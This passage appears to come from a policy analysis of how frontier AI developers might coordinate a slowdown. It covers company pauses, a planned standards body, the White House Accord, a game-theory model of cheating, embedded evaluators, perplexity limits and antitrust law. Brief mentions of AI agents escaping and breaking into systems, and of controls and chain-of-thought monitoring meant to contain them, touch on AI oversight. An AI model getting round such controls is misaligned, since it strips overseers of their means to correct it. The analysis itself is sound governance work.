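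These pauses are also weaker evidence of restraint than they appear. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work of their own that had recently gone wrong, which a purely selfish company might also do to avoid lawsuits and another embarrassing break-in. To show that it would slow down for everyone's sake, a company would have to do so without having just had an accident of its own.

### Amodei's three steps

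On 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing down the whole industry in three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, though Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify them.

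Anthropic committed only to the first step, regardless of what its rivals did. This was a sensible place to begin because a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, and they could later verify a slowdown. Anthropic had not yet promised to slow development. It did not break any promise when it released Opus 5.5 ten days later, because pacing, as Amodei defined it, allows training and releases to continue.

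The leaders of the other three companies also supported a slowdown in principle, but only Sam Altman promised to match a specific step by Anthropic. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to the Associated Press. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but thought OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting. Musk posted that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis supported the call as well. In July he had asked the United States to set up an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

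Some powerful people rejected the idea. President Trump described warnings about AI as hoaxes. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose sales could fall if AI development slowed, said predictions of human extinction had no basis in science.

By the end of November the first step was under way. Anthropic had worked with evaluators from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, though thezvi's doubts about the evaluators' access still applied. The second step had produced plans for common standards but no limit on how fast anyone could progress. On the third, Amodei could point to a hotline the White House had arranged between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

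### A standards body of their own

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a body to set common standards before Amodei published his essay. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

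The companies had preferred federal oversight to a private body, as *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes. The White House considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to reach a consensus among themselves before it became more involved. This account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, which relies on unnamed sources.

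The body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, license independent auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Spelling this out could be useful because many of the promises made in 2023 and 2024 were so vague that a company could claim to have kept them whatever it did. The planners had not agreed whether the body should run tests itself or leave them to the US government's AI standards centre, which some of them think has too few resources.

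They modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. The comparison makes the plan look a little stronger than it is. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business because US law requires nearly all firms that trade with the public to belong to it. But no law would make an AI developer join the new body, so a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

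According to 李, the planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta, although the standards might cover its models later if they became capable enough. The body would decide which models count as frontier models, so its founders would help decide which of their competitors had to meet the standards. Some people in the industry fear that this would shut out developers that publish their models' weights. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations mainly to have an answer to public concern.

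### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the leading developers, since Meta and SpaceXAI signed it too, on 29 September. The signatories promised to introduce internal controls on their AI systems, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review their compliance. The Accord has no legal force.

It also had few dates at first, but CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed on some when they met administration officials on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then it should also announce how it will introduce controls to stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" to have their board committees meet by that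 date.

These deadlines make the Accord easier to judge than most earlier commitments. In January, for example, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. But in early December the first deadline was four weeks away, so no company had yet kept or broken this part of the deal. A company could also meet every deadline without slowing the training or release of any model. The controls address problems like the summer's accidents, which companies have their own reasons to prevent.

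In November a different group, made up of ten AI companies and six governments, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and Cohere. They promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go badly wrong. Two months earlier Cohere had accused the American leaders of forming a cartel, but it was evidently willing to join an agreement with two of them when it was included. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. It was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

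Only OpenAI and Anthropic back all three of these efforts. Google is helping to plan the standards body and signed the Accord, while Meta signed only the Accord. The companies that have committed least include one whose head has publicly opposed new regulation.

### The measures of 30 November

Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model from November to January. This delay differs from the summer's pauses because Amodei did not cite an accident as the reason. He said the company was holding itself to a higher standard of safety and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. With more staff on security, it found and fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself,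 CEO says*.

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial sacrifice because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or almost a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

The delay offsets only part of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's work. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old speed. Even at 1.3 times the old speed, the low end of METR's estimate,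 it would make about 60 weeks' worth. Research on smaller models has also continued during the delay.

A similar calculation gives a rough upper limit on how much time Anthropic would lose through its other measure, the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve its successors. METR thinks that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI, according to Tech Trenches. If Anthropic went back to last year's level of AI help for 14 days, its speed would fall from 2 to about 1.2, and it would lose 5.6 days' work at its current speed. The actual loss should be smaller, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. On the same assumptions, Anthropic would lose at most 24 to 36 days' work to a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build another,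 so a small loss is no objection to it. But a small loss also makes the measure weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up.

The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. It had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, as a risk to investors in the documents for its share sale. Tech Trenches suggests that publicity may have been a motive, but concedes that a false statement in such a document would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something. If anything, the early disclosure makes the delay more credible, because Anthropic warned investors, just before asking them for money, that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors.

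Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WSOC-TV. Some of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, because a group of widely followed share indexes was adding the company that day and many funds had to buy its shares. Still, the rise is at least one counterexample for executives who fear that shareholders would punish any delay.

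OpenAI published its own statement on the same day and announced no new delay. It called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, but did not specify a numerical threshold, a timetable or an enforcer. It also released its perplexity figures, a small concession to its rivals. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to commit to the same. Unlike the old Charter clause, this commitment would leave OpenAI free to compete as long as it judged that humans were still in control.

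Meanwhile, developers kept releasing new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A delay in pretraining affects models that customers would not see for months, so Anthropic gave up nothing it could have sold in November. If the delay makes Anthropic fall behind, that will only become apparent in 2027.

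### Joint acts, parallel acts and statements

Companies act jointly when they commit together to the same thing, and in parallel when each acts on its own, even if the others do something similar at about the same time.

| Act | Kind | What it held back | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025 | Joint | Nothing | Done |
| Standards body | Joint | Nothing | Planned |
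| White House Accord | Joint | Nothing yet | First deadline on 31 December |
| Paris declaration | Joint | Nothing yet | Signed, with no clear enforcement |
| Embedded evaluators | Parallel | Secrecy more than speed | Begun, with disputed access |
| OpenAI's pauses | Parallel | Training and one release | Carried out, by its own account |
| Anthropic's pauses and delays | Parallel | Training, releases and internal use | Partly complete, by its own account |
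| Support for Amodei's call from Musk and Hassabis | Statement | Nothing | No specific promise to keep |
| OpenAI's call for capability thresholds | Statement | Nothing | No agreed values |

No two leading developers have jointly slowed down. Whenever a company has slowed down, it has made that decision on its own and could reverse it without breaking a promise to anyone else.

Parallel acts can still spread through what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which a company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it so as not to lose staff and customers. Embedded evaluators are his best recent example, since Altman promised to match them almost at once and the Accord then asked all its signatories for outside auditors. But it is easier to copy a practice that means giving up some secrecy than one that means losing months of progress. The 14-day wait would be a better test of the race to the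 top, and on the day Anthropic announced it, OpenAI proposed thresholds instead.

Pausing at different times may even have made the companies less confident in one another. Rivals released new models around OpenAI's pause in September and during Anthropic's delay in November. They broke no agreement, because they had never agreed to stop. But a company that held back saw the others carry on, and in an assurance game it needs to expect them to hold back too.

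## Could an agreement to slow down hold?

Developers that agreed to slow down would be tempted every month to cheat, because each could secretly carry on at full speed while the others held back. The agreement would last only if the others could catch a cheater early enough, and make it lose enough, that cheating would leave it worse off.

### When cheating doesn't pay

How early cheating must be caught to deter it depends on how much each developer has to lose. Suppose n equal developers share a profit of 1 each month, so each gets 1/n. A developer that cheats takes the whole profit until the others catch it after T months, and gets nothing from then on. The monthly discount factor, d, is how much a developer values next month's profit compared with the same profit now. At d = 0.95, a dollar next month is worth 95 cents today.

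Keeping the agreement for ever is worth (1/n)/(1 − d). Cheating is worth (1 − d^T)/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good if

d^T ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three developers, the right-hand side is two thirds. The others must catch a cheat within about 7.9 months if d = 0.95, and within about 1.8 months if d = 0.80. With five developers, the limits fall to 4.4 months and one month, because each developer has a smaller share to lose and so gains more by cheating. For the same reason, the developer with the smallest share is the most tempted to cheat. If a developer with a tenth of the profit could take all of it by cheating, the others would have to catch it within about two months at d = 0.95, and within about two weeks at d = 0.80.

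Both values of d seem far too low for an ordinary business, since even at 0.95 a dollar in a year's time is worth only 54 cents today. But a developer may discount the future this heavily if it thinks the race will soon be over. Suppose it believes there is a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody will finish the race and make the agreement worthless. It then expects the finish in 20 months on average, and its d is 0.95 even if it doesn't mind waiting for money. If it puts the chance at 20 per cent a month, it expects the finish in five months and its d is 0.80. Belief in imminent recursive self-improvement therefore makes an agreement seem more necessary but harder to keep. If everyone knew the exact month of the finish, the agreement could collapse. Nobody could punish cheating in the last month, so everyone would cheat then. Developers would then have nothing to lose by cheating a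 month earlier, and so on back to the start.

The condition also assumes that the other developers can punish a cheat, but they could not if its secret training run gave it a decisive strategic advantage. If q is the chance that a cheat gains this advantage before the others catch it, the condition becomes (1 − q)d^T ≥ 1 − 1/n. With three developers, d = 0.95 and q = 0.2, the time limit falls from 7.9 months to about 3.6. If q is more than one third, no value of T is short enough. Faster detection would help by reducing q, but if a developer could gain the advantage with one short run, the others would have to stop that run before it finished.

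However, the model includes only profit. In an assurance game, a developer also wants the slowdown because it fears a catastrophe, and cheating would endanger it along with everyone else. Such a developer would keep an agreement even if breaking it were more profitable.

### What to limit, and when

The terms of an agreement affect how easily a member could cheat. The parties have to settle what starts a slowdown, what they must then stop doing, who decides, and what lets them start again.

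To set a date for slowing down, developers would first have to agree that the danger was near. If-then commitments avoid that argument by tying the slowdown to what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get this help from it, and must delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. A company that thinks this ability is ten years away can sign as readily as one that expects it next year. But somebody has to judge when a model has the ability, and the developer whose model is closest to having it has the most reason to deny it.

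A cap on the computing power used in training would be easier to measure, but it would loosen over time as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run under the cap could achieve what had once taken nine times as much computing power. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that such rules can quickly go out of date. A system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, as well as on training. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers as a whole instead of particular models. A pact among a few named companies could also apply to each company as a whole.

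Recent experience at Anthropic supports their warning. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent doubling in the company's rate of progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Much of that acceleration could therefore have happened even under a cap on the growth of computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei proposes capability thresholds set by a qualified agency, which would block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. He does not suggest values for the thresholds.

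Developers could also limit what they do with new models internally, as Anthropic does with its 14-day wait. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests a broader version if pacing becomes necessary. Once automated AI research passed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made further automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. Companies would sacrifice less than if they left chips idle, so they would have less reason to cheat. But compliance would be harder to check, because a chip doing forbidden research looks much like one doing safety research.

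Deciding when a slowdown should end raises a similar problem. Anyone can check whether a fixed period has passed, but the period may end before the safeguards are ready. If the slowdown instead lasts until the safeguards are ready, someone has to judge when they are. Anthropic's delay in pretraining combines a fixed period with a readiness condition, and only Anthropic judges whether that condition is met.

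### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) puts these choices together in a scheme where one developer's discovery stops all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers have their most advanced models tested for dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
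3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Other developers improve their own safeguards where necessary.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

A developer that finds a danger would lose less ground by admitting it, because its rivals would have to stop too. Every developer would also have a reason to share safety research, since a rival's failure could halt its own work. But a developer that didn't want a pause could avoid one by not looking very hard for danger, so it matters who runs the tests. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

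| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
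| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing needs no contract or law, but Alaga and Schuett like it least. Money, prestige and national interests may outweigh public pressure, and a single developer that refused to take part might cause severe harm. A binding agreement would be better, though they doubt developers would sign one. They think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between useful and realistic. It would apply the same tests to everyone and be less biased than the companies, but the companies would have to trust it with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. Eventually Alaga and Schuett want the law to require pauses, which would involve a democratic government and give the best compliance. But laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them.

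In 2023, they thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could act as a mutual auditor. METR now has researchers inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But Anthropic's announced terms let METR publish its findings, not stop work at Anthropic, let alone at a rival. The separate pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's break-ins came closest to the voluntary version.

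Alaga and Schuett name several obstacles besides competition law. Developers might train models to pass the tests without making them safe, so testers would need to keep some of the tests secret. A developer might also have one model tested and release another. To prevent this, its computing provider could check that the weights of the tested and released models had the same digital fingerprint. But developers often update models after release, which would change the fingerprint.

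Pauses can also do little to slow capability gains. Some safety research makes models more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both less harmful and more useful. Developers might also keep improving their algorithms on small models, then leap ahead when the pause ends. Alaga and Schuett suggest restricting data and computing power during a pause and limiting how much safety research may increase capabilities. Another danger is that a developer might call a pause for selfish reasons, either to keep its rivals behind or to catch up with them.

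They consider trade secrets a less serious obstacle and suggest that auditors could examine model weights in secure rooms. Experience since then suggests they were too optimistic.

### What embedded evaluators can see

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Employees may talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these assessments but can require cuts in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

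Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR's access used to be much more limited. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February. METR's evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a review can test a company's argument but is poorly suited to finding what the company has left out. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

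Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. Bank examiners are backed by the state, whereas METR's researchers are there because Anthropic let them in. There are also very few of them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He considers the arrangement a pilot. Even a pilot could discourage cheating if the company couldn't predict where the researchers would look.

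The gaps in access that thezvi complains of are a serious problem for an agreement to slow down. A better architecture could let a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power, and architecture is one of the subjects Anthropic keeps from METR. METR's researchers might see a sudden improvement in test results without learning what caused it.

METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, shows that outsiders can learn things about a developer that they can't pass on. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but Anthropic then removed a lot from the public version. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that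 the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He also said that the study had begun well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, so it is only indirect evidence of how they will work.

A pact could avoid part of this conflict if evaluators told the other members only whether a company was complying. Those members would then learn little about the company's methods, but they would have to trust the evaluators' judgement without seeing the evidence.

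The study, which lasted 11 weeks, also gives a rough idea of how long detection might take. In the three-developer example, an investigation of that length would be fast enough at d = 0.95 but too slow at d = 0.80. Anthropic was helping METR, so investigating a developer that was hiding something could take longer. Permanent evaluators should be faster because they don't have to start from nothing.

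### Other ways to catch a cheat

A large training run occupies many chips for weeks. Records of who used which chips, and for how long, could reveal a secret run, especially if a cloud company kept them. A developer with its own data centres, such as Google, would keep its own records, so outsiders would have to check them against something else, such as electricity use. Governments could track where the chips go, but that goes beyond a private agreement between developers.

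Even perfect records would miss algorithmic progress. They might show that a training run stayed under a cap, but not that a new method had made it several times as effective. They would also reveal little about how a developer used its existing models. A company could keep to a cap on training while using thousands of copies of an unreleased model to develop its successor.

Rivals who monitored only released models would learn about new capabilities months late. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models had driven Anthropic's acceleration, and that the company had finished training one of them in July. METR first described the models publicly more than three months later. Anthropic broke no agreement by keeping them private, but a pact that limited capability would need to cover models by the time they finished training, if not earlier.

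Employees might notice violations that evaluators missed and that don't appear in records. Alaga and Schuett suggest that employees could report violations to an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. The more people who know about a secret project, the harder it is to hide. If 50 people know, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any month, the chance that at least one reports it within two months is 87 per cent. If five people know, it is 18 per cent. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, so some might well be willing to report a breach. But employees who own shares could lose money by reporting one, and as AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people.

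Developers could also report incidents to one another, directly or through a third party such as an auditor or the Frontier Model Forum. Reports would help other companies fix the same fault and could trigger a joint pause. They are less useful for catching cheats, because a secret run in which nothing goes wrong produces no incident to report. Companies can also be slow to report, as Google was with Gemini's break-ins. In the three-developer example, Google's delay of about four months would be within the limit at d = 0.95 but more than twice the limit at d = 0.80.

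### OpenAI's proposed limit

Under OpenAI's statement of 30 November, the limits on AI's intelligence relative to people could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Sam Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He expects that the need to monitor and align models will limit progress in the near future, and thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

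Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the most specific part of the plan eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have achieved a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI. One example would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He thinks limits are urgent because AI could start making fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, faster than researchers could improve their monitoring methods.

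Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower score still means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, which is the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely choices for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. A perplexity limit could therefore stop developers before they reached abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

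He concedes four weaknesses. One is that scores from different developers are hard to compare, because they use different test sets and train on different data. Their models also split text into different pieces, called tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.8 on each, while another splits it into 80 and scores 1.0 on each. Their total uncertainty about the passage is the same, but the first model's lower score makes it look like the better predictor.

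This problem seems solvable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its own model, using OpenAI's test set and the same way of dividing text. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead of per token, which would put both models in the example on the same scale. But he said Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set was a special case, so developers would still need new test sets they could share.

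Another weakness is that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. A low score suggests that a model may have new abilities, but it doesn't show which ones, how dangerous they are, or how far the model is from human ability, which is what OpenAI ultimately wants to limit. To turn the principle into a rule, developers would have to agree on how to use perplexity to estimate a model's ability relative to humans.

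Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching models to reason step by step greatly increased their abilities without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have permitted nearly all the progress of those years. A limit on perplexity alone would also push developers towards progress it doesn't measure, which is a strong reason to combine it with tests of what models can do.

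Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. An improvement from 0.80 to 0.70 would cover half the remaining distance if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but five sixths of it if the lowest were 0.68. Pachocki expects that near the lowest possible score, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence. Equal improvements in perplexity could therefore become more dangerous over time.

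A perplexity limit would also change how developers might cheat. They usually want their models to score well on tests, but under the limit they would want the models to look worse at prediction than they were. A developer could exclude text resembling the test set from its training data, or report an older model's score. Evaluators would need to run the test themselves, on a model they knew to be the developer's newest.

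Some researchers at METR nevertheless welcomed the proposal. One thought perplexity was a much better measure for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei also called the proposal a step towards a common measure. But the proposal still has no numerical limit and no enforcer.

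### What could the others do to a cheat?

Under Alaga and Schuett's private pausing agreement, a developer that broke the contract would owe a fine, and an independent arbitrator would settle disputes. The fine would have to be very large. If a developer expected to gain $10 billion by cheating and thought it had an even chance of escaping detection, a fine of less than $20 billion would not deter it. Courts often can't force a company to keep such a promise, so a developer could keep breaking the agreement and pay the fine. Alaga and Schuett suggest linking fines to revenue. Members could also deposit money with a third party in advance, which would make the fine easier to collect. But no fine would deter a developer that expected to win the whole race by cheating.

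The other members could also expel a developer that broke the agreement, or publicise the breach, which might make it lose customers and staff. Expulsion would hurt only if membership were valuable, for example because members shared safety research that outsiders didn't get. Cloud companies could write into their contracts that developers must observe pauses, and cut off those that didn't, although this wouldn't work on a developer with its own data centres. Competition law may rule out some of these penalties.

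The simplest response to cheating is for everyone to start racing again. This penalty is weaker than the loss of all profit in the first model, because the cheat still earns something from racing. Suppose each of three developers earns half as much from racing as from keeping the agreement. For the agreement to hold, the others must then catch a cheat within about 4.4 months at d = 0.95, instead of 7.9, and within one month at d = 0.80, instead of 1.8.

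If the other developers responded to cheating by racing again, they would endanger themselves too, so a cheat might bet that they would rather forgive the violation. A threat of a limited response would be more credible. If one developer trained a forbidden model for six weeks, the agreement could allow each of the others six weeks of the same work. That would remove much of the cheat's advantage without ending the slowdown, though everyone would end up closer to the danger.

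False alarms are another reason to prefer limited penalties. A developer's models might improve suddenly because it cheated, or because it found a better algorithm within the rules. Suppose evaluators check three honest developers every month, and each check has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly finding a breach. The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 52 per cent. If every alarm ended the agreement, it would probably collapse within the year even though nobody had cheated. The members could investigate each alarm before punishing anyone, but that would give a real cheat more time.

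The leading developers currently have no joint limit to enforce. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic also told investors in its share prospectus, as quoted by thezvi, that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

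## Would competition law allow it?

An agreement among developers to slow down could be illegal because it resembles a cartel. In an ordinary cartel, competitors agree to sell less so that they can charge more, and developers that agree to delay better models are also agreeing to hold back what they sell.

Suppose three developers each plan to spend $10 billion this year on a new model, mainly because each fears losing customers to the other two. If they all agree to wait a year, each can put off the spending and still keep its customers, who keep paying the same price for an older model. The customers miss out on the better model whether the developers wanted to prevent a catastrophe or to save money.

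### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any benefits. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

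The Justice Department can prosecute or sue offenders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments and customers can also sue. Customers who win can collect three times what they lost, known as treble damages. If a joint pause cost customers $500 million, a court could award them $1.5 billion, and they could collect all of it from any one developer that took part.

But section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that pauses on its own doesn't violate it, even if its rivals pause at about the same time, because parallel behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. Anthropic's delay in pretraining therefore carries little risk under section 1, but a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to delay together would carry a lot.

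### From incident reports to a joint pause

Most safety cooperation is probably legal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks courts would likely uphold most of it under the rule of reason. The legal risk rises as developers move from sharing what they know to agreeing on what they will build or sell.

Incident reports carry the least antitrust risk. If OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped, Google can fix the same fault, and neither company has promised to sell less. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC took a similar view of companies that warn one another about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack, but not prices, output or strategic plans. A report that revealed when a developer meant to release its next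 model would therefore be riskier.

Common tests are also fairly safe under competition law, unless they give a developer an early look at its rivals' products. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in their 2025 exchange, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Testing unreleased models would do more for safety, because developers could fix faults before release, but it would also show each company what its competitor was about to sell.

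A shared release standard is closer to a limit on output. Developers could publish a common standard and each decide separately what to do about a model that failed it, but if they agreed that nobody would release such a model, they would be restricting supply. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives an example in which such a restriction might help the public. A presidential order asks developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but a company that did so alone would give its rivals a 60-day advantage. They could solve this problem by all agreeing to wait 90 days, but a court might treat that agreement as an illegal limit on output.

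A joint pause on training carries the most legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see the pause as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, even though the developers would not be withdrawing anything already on sale. Felstead applies the law to Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pausing carries little risk because there is no agreement, and pausing because the law requires it carries none. A contract between developers could be illegal per se. A mutual auditor would be easier to defend because each developer would sign only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test would still stop another's work.

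The features that make a pause likely to last also make it easier to attack in court. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that commitments, notifications, checks and penalties all help to prove that an agreement exists. A contract with a $20 billion fine for cheating might keep its members honest, but it would also give a plaintiff strong evidence of an agreement.

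### Why safety may not be a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a society of engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

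Developers who say a race to build AI is too dangerous are making much the same argument. Suppose a joint pause delays a better model by six weeks and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. A court that considered only competition would count the delay as harm and ignore the lower risk.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause that was monitored and began only after a failed test. He reasons that an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developers, and competition for customers does little to protect those people.

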